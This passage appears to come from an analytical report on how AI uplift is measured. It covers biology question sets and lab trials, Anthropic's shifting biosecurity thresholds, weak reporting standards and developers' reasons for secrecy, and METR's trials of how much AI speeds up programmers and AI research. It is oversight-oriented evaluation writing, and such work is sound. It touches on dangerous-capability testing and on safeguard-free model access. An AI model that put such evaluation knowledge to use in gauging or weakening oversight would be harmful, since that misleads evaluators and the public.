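Every row except the last is a surrogate for the last, although people commonly treat the first as a proxy and the third as the real thing. A laboratory trial costs far more than a test because it needs benches, staff and weeks of participants' time, but its cost is not evidence of how well its result predicts an attack.

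Some medical surrogates have failed even though they were close to what patients care about. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, increased the amount of blood the heart pumped and let people exercise for longer. Exercise is a much better measure of a patient's life than blood flow, and being able to do more of it is a benefit in itself. Yet in a randomized trial that Fleming and DeMets describe, 29 percent of people taking milrinone died, compared with 23 percent of those taking a placebo.

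Measuring a later stage of the chain removes some reasons for doubt. A laboratory trial, for example, tests directly whether novices can follow the model's advice at a bench. But later measurements can also be noisier. Only nine people in Active Site's trial finished the core tasks, so chance most affected the measure closest to a real project. A precise result from an early stage may sometimes predict more than an imprecise one from a later stage, but researchers can find out only by measuring both.

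The trial by Hong and colleagues contains a small example of the problem. The AI group trailed at only one of the 22 steps they tracked, the last step of DNA assembly. Chance could explain a difference this small, but a study that stopped one step earlier would have reported that the AI group was ahead.

### Novices, experts and AI on the same questions

Scale AI's digital study of novices is a good test case because it found a large effect near the beginning of the chain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program,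 to work with or without AI, mostly on one longer task each. The AI users could choose among many models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

The study's headline 4.16-fold gain in accuracy with AI (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. That is still a big gain, although people with AI got more than four in five problems wrong.

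One of the sets, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the study, novices averaged 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while expert virologists averaged 22.2 percent.

The experts' average of 22 percent is less poor than it looks because the scoring is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for identifying every correct one and no others. Someone with a 75 percent chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question right only 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵), assuming the judgements were independent.

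The novices' lead over the experts is less secure than it looks. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The novices also answered only 60 of the VCT's questions, with two people on each. Even if both had used AI every time, there would be only 120 answers, and the 95 percent interval for their accuracy would be about 20 to 36 percent, which includes the experts' 22 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3 percent and experts 31.0 percent, but the same calculation gives an interval of about 30 to 52 percent, which again includes the experts' score. On a third test, of molecular biology, the experts led with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3.

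Developers often quote scores on these tests, but small differences in method can make the scores hard to compare with the experts'. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only the VCT's text questions, because the other 172 require images. The tests are also becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. In that report, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on the pathogen test.

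AI often did better alone than with a novice. Models alone scored 49.2 percent on the molecular biology test, about twice the score of people using them, and 60.5 percent on a broader test of biology research skills, where people with AI scored 42.2 percent. So the models' own scores overstated what these users achieved with them. Zhang and colleagues found a clear exception on a very difficult general test, where people with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model scored 21.1 percent. But that comparison used only 18 questions, each answered by one person, and a few participants had found some of the questions posted online.

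The longest exercise, a virology design problem of up to 13 hours, was the only one of the eight sets in which AI users did not outscore the others. They averaged 53.4 percent and the others 58.2 percent, but the difference was not significant. The team had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance, which removed much of the searching that AI might have helped with, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the gain disappears as tasks become more like a real project.

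### What the clash with the laboratory result means

Active Site's trial, which used models from the same period, found no significant gain in laboratory completion. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core laboratory tasks by the same 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 23 percent, and 17 or 18 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, instead of the four who did. The success rate would have been about 3.4 times as high, which is above Hong and colleagues' 95 percent interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62.

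A gain as large as the one Zhang and colleagues measured on questions did not carry over to finishing the laboratory work, though a smaller gain might have. A forecast of the laboratory result based on the question scores would have been badly wrong, as the predictions of the trial's forecasters were.

The comparison can't show why, because the two studies differed in more than their tasks and scoring. Half of Active Site's novices were studying a biological science, while the ten people who answered the question sets together had almost no background in biology, and AI may help people more when they start with less knowledge. But Active Site's models, unlike Zhang and colleagues', had no safety filters, which should have favored the laboratory group.

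Part of the explanation is probably that AI supplies knowledge, while laboratory work also requires skilled hands. But about half of the AI users in Rodriguez and colleagues' recount had already failed at the computer stage of DNA assembly, so "digital" is too broad a category for predicting where AI will help.

Zhang and colleagues write that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about specialized expertise but provide little evidence about tacit knowledge, because the study involved no laboratory work. They acknowledge that how their findings translate to the laboratory is an open question.

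The laboratory trial and the question sets measured different things, so their conflicting results don't show that the trial was right and the question sets wrong. The laboratory result is also a surrogate. If newer models help an attacker mainly by answering questions, while hired or recruited people do the bench work, the question sets might be the better guide.

### How many studies validation would take

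To validate test questions as a surrogate for laboratory success, researchers would need many trials that measured uplift on both, using the same models and the same kind of participants. They could then check whether the models that raised test scores most also raised laboratory success most.

Very few trials could contribute. Hong and colleagues name three earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, including the Los Alamos pilot, and describe such studies as rare, small or short. Their own trial brought the total to four by February 2026. None of the four is known to have also measured its participants' uplift on a standard biology test. Active Site's trial comes closest, because it recorded the materials people requested as well as what they produced. But its participants switched freely among models, so it could provide only one comparison, between AI and no AI.

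Even ten suitable trials would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose each measured both gains perfectly and the correlation between them was 0.7, which would make test scores a moderately useful guide. The 95 percent interval for that correlation would run from about 0.13 (nearly worthless) to 0.92 (excellent). With 40 trials, it would still run from 0.50 to 0.83. Real trials the size of Active Site's would also measure each gain far from perfectly. At the $1.9 million that Active Site spent, ten trials would cost $19 million and 40 would cost $76 million.

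Cheaper versions are possible. A team already running a laboratory trial could give every participant a short test, with the same access to AI as they have at the bench, for very little extra money. Researchers could also start by comparing adjacent stages, such as testing whether graders' scores for a written plan predict the same person's success in carrying out a harmless version of it. Prentice's point about treatments applies here too, so researchers would have to keep checking that the relationship holds. A relationship established with chatbots that answer questions might not hold for AI systems that order supplies or operate equipment themselves.

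The comparison with medicine does not extend to the final outcome. CAST could overturn a surrogate because its investigators went on to count deaths, and 78 people had died by the time of the first report. With enough money, researchers studying AI could check each stage against the next as far as a complete but harmless project, but they have no count of attacks to check that project against.

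## Anthropic's uplift trials and studies run by AI developers

AI developers also run human trials that assess written plans in place of actual attacks, and they use the results when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the longest series of these trials. It usually compares people who use Claude with people who have only the internet, and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes on each model's tests and safeguards. The trials found clear gains in the written plans, but the task, the participants and the threshold for concern changed from one model to the next.

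### Novices with Claude Opus 4

To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic recruited novices through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

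Participants with Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for the control group, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift. The uplift with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was 1.70-fold. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower figure, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out danger. It released the model with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Concern also came from Deloitte specialists, who questioned the model over three days and reported substantially increased risk in parts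 of the process.

With the control group scoring 25 percent, no model could have reached the upper threshold of a 5-times uplift, because a perfect score in the other group would be only 4 times as high. Anthropic offered an alternative test, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible gap was 0.75. Anthropic based the thresholds on a threat analysis that it did not set out in the card, so readers can't tell whether anyone had considered how well the control group might do.

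Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points without defining the range. If 13 is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If 13 is the margin of error of the average, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, the trial shows that Claude helped people write better plans, but not whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

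### Experts with Claude Opus 4.5

By November 2025 Anthropic was asking the harder question of whether its models could help moderately resourced state programmes. It calls the safeguards for that danger ASL-4. To test Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates or similar expertise to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which listed 18 possible critical failures.

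Anthropic wrote that it had preregistered two warning signs: an uplift of more than 2 times, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among people using the model. The uplift was 1.97 times, and the average was 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-3.

Claude's headline ratios of 2.53 in May and 1.97 in November are not comparable, so the drop does not show that Claude became less helpful. In May, novices wrote a whole plan, while in November, experts, who can do more without help, wrote one virus protocol. On the expert task, the ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Even that comparison is loose, because the Opus 4 groups had two days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. The extra time also helped people without the model, so Anthropic divided each score by that of its own control group.

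The 1.97 shows how fragile a ratio is. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the control average must have been about

0.668 / 1.97 ≈ 0.339

The uplift would have exceeded a factor of 2 if the control group's average had been half a percentage point lower, just under 0.334. According to a later card, the control group had 11 people. If one of them had scored 6 points lower out of 100, which could easily happen by chance, the average would have dropped by 6 / 11, or about 0.55 points, and the result would have counted as a warning.

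A ratio near 2 is also about twice as sensitive to the control group's average as to the average of the group using the model. One of the ten people using the model would have needed to score about 10 points higher to have the same effect. Reporting the gap in points, here about 33 out of 100, avoids this problem. Readers would then not mistake 1.97 for a precise measurement that fell safely short of 2, though they still would not know whether a gap of 33 points is dangerous.

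Anthropic later reported different scores for Opus 4.5. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, it gave the average as 0.61 and the failures as 5.6, and its account of the trial didn't explain the change. Anthropic had said the previous November that it was asking more virologists for feedback, so it may have had the protocols regraded. The average fell by nearly six times its original distance from the warning level.

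### A higher bar for alarm

The virus protocol trial continued through two more models.

| Model | People using it | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | Shown in a chart | 4.3 |

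People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor, although Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and with ten people in each group, the drop could easily be due to chance.

In the same card, Anthropic changed the warning level from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, so a model now had to help people much more to reach it. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the new level better reflected the obstacles people face in carrying out a complex protocol. It no longer mentioned the other warning sign, an uplift of more than 2 times.

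Two months later, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have counted as a warning under the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic had announced the change before it published this result, and Opus 4.6 would not have met either threshold, so there is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to accommodate a result it already had, though it did so when its models were getting close to the old threshold.

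There was a decent argument for doing so. Anthropic had warned in November that the original level was very conservative, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Suppose each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. An average of 4.5 means a 25 percent chance of each, and the chance of a protocol with none is

0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 180. At an average of 1.8, the chance is 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15, or about one in seven. Real failures are not independent, since someone who understands the work will avoid many of them at once, but the calculation suggests that the old level was very cautious and the new one is late for an early warning. If one in seven biologists can write a protocol without a fatal mistake, a safety team would want to have heard sooner. The share of protocols with no critical failures, or the number of failures in the best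 one, would be a better measure than the average. Anthropic did report that the best protocol written with Mythos Preview contained two.

The trial's purpose also changed. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic used it to check for ASL-4 danger. After replacing its policy in February 2026, Anthropic listed the trial in the Mythos Preview card as evidence about known biological weapons, the less serious of two dangers under the new rules. That classification is reasonable because the task is based on a published virus. It also means that a bad result would no longer have counted directly towards the more serious threshold, which concerns new weapons.

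Anthropic wrote that protocols made with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the control group, which had only six people. Readings of its chart of average scores differ. One puts the averages at 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an unofficial set of notes on the card, puts the lowest control average at 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4. The old warning level was a ratio of 2, which lies between these two figures. The chart also includes the Opus 4.5 trial and its separate control group, so the two readings may refer to different control groups.

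### Smaller exercises and stricter safeguards

Anthropic used different standards for concern in its other human trials. In a trial for the Opus 4.6 card, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic's threshold for concern required a significant difference and at least some complete successes, and the graders did not broadly judge any plan both creative and likely to work. The model therefore remained below the threshold, although a doubling would have exceeded the one used in the virus trial a few months earlier.

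Ten biologists tried to construct a catastrophic scenario using Mythos Preview, but Anthropic described no control group that would show how much the model added. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for new weapons, and acknowledged in the same system card that its assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgement.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It no longer listed the virus protocol trial among its tests. It had five teams of three work on catastrophic scenarios, and compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" in the chemistry trial but didn't say whether the result was statistically significant. Because the control group had three people, each person's result made up a third of the group's average.

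In the exercise that worried Anthropic most, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant disease specialist and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair had the model, so the comparison can't show what it added. Graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed between 40 and 95 working days, but nobody tested this.

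Anthropic nevertheless made its strictest decision on biology so far. It concluded that the model might be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas but had not crossed the company's threshold for new weapons. It released Fable 5 with filters that block frontier biological research and kept the full biological abilities for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement, with additional biology safeguards on the version for general use.

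Anthropic tightened its safeguards on the basis of a very small exercise, although it had earlier left them unchanged after a larger trial that narrowly missed a preregistered level. These decisions need not be inconsistent, because Anthropic weighs trials alongside expert opinion and automated tests. That is sensible with samples this small, but it means outsiders can't predict how the company would respond to a particular result.

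### What other developers disclose

Most developers have published less than this. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu. The comparison dates from July 2025, a year before Amazon published its study of four kinds of weapon, and it evidently didn't count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

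Meta has described human testing without publishing detailed results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, and that those with Meta's model showed no significant uplift. Meta said an analysis had confirmed that the sample was large enough, but it did not report the sample size, the teams' scores or how large an effect the study could have missed. As OpenAI's 2024 study showed, "no significant uplift" means little without those figures. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) also mentions uplift testing but gives no results.

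OpenAI's better-known laboratory work since then is *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), in which a model proposed improvements to a standard cloning procedure and scientists carried them out. The study shows what a model can contribute to a laboratory, but it did not compare people with and without the model. Developers also support outside research. For example, the Frontier Model Forum helped fund Active Site's trial, so a company with no published trial may still have paid for one.

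### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, because developers' reports often leave out basic information. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They found that developers often give the results of private tests with little documentation, or claim that a model beats the human average without saying who the humans were. Some test a model only with its safeguards on, which hides what it could do if someone got around them. Developers also change public tests without fully explaining how. OpenAI, for example, turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model, which may have improved the test but made the scores harder to compare.

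Under the standard, a developer should explain six things: the threat a test relates to and what result would indicate danger; how it built and graded the test; how it got the model to perform at its best; how the model scored and with what uncertainty; how people scored; and how all this led to a conclusion. On the last point, McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether anyone notably disagreed, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

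Their first version is mainly for benchmarks and has only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, in an appendix. But many of the items also apply to such studies, and they show where Anthropic's accounts of its trials have improved.

| Information | Claude Opus 4 trial | Mythos Preview protocol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Result that would cause concern | Given | Given |
| Number of participants | A range | Exact, for each group |
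| Graders | Firm named, number of people not given | Not given |
| Agreement between graders | Not given | Not given |
| Model's safeguards | Removed | Removed |
| Uncertainty | A range with no definition | "Significantly better", with no interval in the text |

The most important gap is information on how closely graders agree. The scores depend on people's judgements of written protocols, and the average moved from 0.67 to 0.61 between cards, which suggests that those judgements vary.

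McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as an example of a test that can be very informative but may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the method. They say their standard covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is.

### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for doubt

Developers are in some ways the right people to run these trials. They have versions of their models without safeguards, which outsiders rarely get. RAND's participants complained of refusals because they lacked such versions. Developers can also run a trial before release, when the result can still change the decision. Some secrecy is justified too, because a rubric that lists 18 ways for a virus protocol to fail would help someone trying to write one that works.

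A developer that runs its own trial chooses the task, the threshold, the date and the wording, and it earns money from releasing the model. Anthropic's record doesn't suggest that it hides bad news. It tightened safeguards for Opus 4 after a result below its own threshold, and outsiders can trace the changes to the virus trial only because Anthropic published them. Yet all of those changes made the trial less likely to raise an alarm. Anthropic raised the threshold, dropped one warning sign, assigned the test to a less serious danger, and then did not run it. Each change has an innocent explanation. For instance, Anthropic already applied safeguards against known biological weapons, so another trial on a known virus may have seemed unnecessary. An outside committee might have made the same choices, but readers would have had more reason to accept them.

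Developers can also have an incentive to report high uplift. An alarming result makes a company's model look powerful, and may help the company argue for regulation that burdens its rivals more. Anyone who suspects developers of bias should therefore want independent checks on high results as well as low ones.

Experts who test the models are poorly placed to provide that check. When OpenAI invited specialists to join its red-teaming network in 2023, it warned them that projects were often subject to non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements keep dangerous details private, but a broad one also prevents graders from saying that the task was unrealistic or that the published summary was too reassuring. System cards usually present the experts' views in the developer's words. A narrower agreement could keep the dangerous biological details and the unreleased model confidential while leaving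 graders free to comment on the study's design and on how the company described their findings.

### The missing antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined what happens in medicine when the organisation that pays for trials also decides which ones people see. It compared the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with journal articles. Companies had to register their trials with the FDA if they wanted to use them to get a drug approved, so the agency had the results even when no journal published them.

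| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 94 percent of antidepressant trials appeared to have worked, but according to the FDA, 51 percent had. The drugs still beat placebo overall, but their average effect looked about a third larger in the journals than in the agency's files. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Reading the journals carefully would not have revealed the problem, because the articles needed to see it were never published.

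The FDA had judged the 11 trials in the first column of the second row to be negative or questionable, but the articles presented them as successes, in some cases by emphasising a different outcome from the one the researchers had planned to use. Even if it published every trial it ran, an AI developer that wanted to report little uplift could do the same by switching from a ratio to a count of failures, or from an average to the number of complete successes.

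Nobody can repeat Turner's comparison for AI, because no agency has a list of the trials, and the interviews by Paskov and colleagues showed that some trials will probably never be published.

Medicine's main remedy was the public registry. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law required sponsors of many trials to post their results. A registry shows readers which trials exist, but it works only if someone enforces the rules. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had reported on time for only 41 percent of the trials whose results were due under the US law.

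Anthropic says it preregistered its thresholds, but its accounts of the trials cite no public record. A registry for uplift trials could require a developer to record, before recruiting anyone, the model, the kind of task, the size of each group, what the control group may use, the main outcome and the level that would cause concern. A government institute could hold the task and the rubric under seal. If the developer then changed the threshold or abandoned the trial, the public entry would show it. Companies don't want to announce unreleased models, so an entry could stay closed until the model was released or a fixed number of months had passed, whichever came first.

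### How far outside review reaches

Outsiders already test Anthropic's models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week to test Opus 4.5 and another to test Opus 4.6. Its staff were probing the models, which is different from checking how Anthropic recruited its trial participants or scored their protocols. A reviewer of the trial would need the plan, the individual scores and the graders' comments.

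People working inside the company could get those more easily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might learn of trials that never reached a system card, and could see why a threshold had changed. That would require terms that give them access to contractors' data as well as to the models, and permission to publish a disagreement. The pledge is less than a month old and has not yet been tested on an uplift trial.

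Later in September, six companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor but has no legal force. Existing laws regulate how developers report results more than how they run trials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, with similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets rules for running human trials or requires developers to register them. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to covering the trials themselves, because it lists human uplift studies among the methods a developer can use. Companies that sign it send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, though the public may see only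 a summary.

Much will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they check only that a company followed its own procedures, they could approve a trial with three controls and a threshold raised since the last round, as long as the procedures allowed both.

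## METR's trial with software developers and how fast results age

Even an honest, fully audited trial covers only the models its participants used, and companies replace those models every few months. The clearest example of a result going out of date comes from software development. In early 2025, METR, the non-profit for which Righetti wrote about the Active Site trial, measured how much AI helped programmers, but within a year it could no longer repeat the measurement in the same way.

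Programmers' productivity is evidence about risk because much of AI research is programming. If AI makes a company's own researchers much faster, the company can build more capable models sooner, leaving less time to find each model's dangers and prepare safeguards. METR (2025) calls tracking this acceleration a top priority and considers its trial's method promising as an early warning that AI is automating AI research. Anthropic's safety rules also include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company seems to have crossed it already.

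### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 16 experienced developers, who were paid $150 an hour to work on software they already helped maintain. They had an average of five years' experience on these projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. Every developer therefore worked both with and without AI, as in a crossover trial.

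The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The main outcome was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took an estimated 19 percent longer to complete jobs with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages showed a 34 percent slowdown, but random assignment had put slightly harder jobs in the AI condition, judging by forecasts made beforehand, and the team adjusted for this.

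The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent. The developers could judge fairly well which jobs would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time each job took, but they couldn't tell whether AI was making them faster. This is a good reason to distrust any study that measures uplift by asking people how much AI helped them.

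Screen recordings and interviews suggested some causes. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for people working on unfamiliar code, and that future models might speed up these developers.

### Developers who would not work without AI

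METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR does not trust the numbers showing that the original developers went from being slower with AI to being faster. This is mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably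 made people less willing to take part, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 60 percent on the other three, or 21.5 percent overall. If the developer submits only the first seven, even a perfect trial will show a saving of 5 percent. Random assignment prevents bias in the comparison among submitted tasks, but it can't correct for the tasks people leave out.

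The comparison between working with and without AI had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that would take longest without AI, working without it looks faster than it is. Developers who used AI agents, which work without constant supervision, often did something unrelated while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them.

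METR concludes, largely from conversations with participants, that developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, and thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and gets a speedup of about 20 percent. Its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favor high speedups, so the figure is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as an estimate of the true speedup.

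Laboratory trials could run into the same problem. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment from Active Site's trial, so keen AI users may have stayed away from it too. Once the trial started, there was little sign that people left because they were denied AI, since 13 of the 77 people in the AI group and 12 of the 76 in the internet group left or missed too many sessions. But that was in 2025, and students in 2027 may be less willing to go eight weeks without AI.

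### What METR tried instead

METR considered several redesigns, including shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each developer to use AI on either all tasks or none. The second option would stop developers from holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, but would probably make more of them refuse to join.

METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or Fable 5 from June. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Giving everyone the same task also prevents participants from holding back tasks that AI would help with most.

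However, this design measures what a newer model adds to an older one, which is how OpenAI tends to use the word "uplift". To learn how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI, a team would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps, and measuring that again requires people willing to work without AI. METR (2026) points out that such comparisons may become more expensive as AI improves, because the work takes longer by hand. At $50 an hour, the 20-hour job the developer avoided would cost $1,000 without AI and $100 with it.

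Surveys are much cheaper than trials. When METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for jobs that would not be worth doing without it, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. The gain in value matters more for the speed of AI research. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

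METR (2026) also estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using a coding agent. A language model judged how long each job would have taken by hand, which gave estimates of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

To study the question that prompted its original trial, METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data on training and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

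This evidence is closer to the question than a trial of volunteers fixing bugs, but the 80 percent figure doesn't come from a randomized experiment. Staff polls can't replace one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called the polls very weak evidence, and the 2025 trial supports that judgment. Outsiders also have little to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

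A company could produce better evidence when it introduces a new model. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release technology in phases because they can't give it to everyone at once. If Anthropic chose at random which researchers got a new model first, nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. This would work for studying productivity but not misuse, since no company could wait to see which customers attempted an attack.

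### From the first session to publication

Biology trials take much longer. Righetti writes in a post for METR that a team of four worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. He compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. He argues that the shortage of people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

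Laboratory sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received two new models, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

METR's time horizon is one measure of how much models improved in those six months. It is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By these estimates, the horizon quadrupled between the end of the trial and its publication. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very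 uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the true increase could be less than twofold or more than twentyfold.

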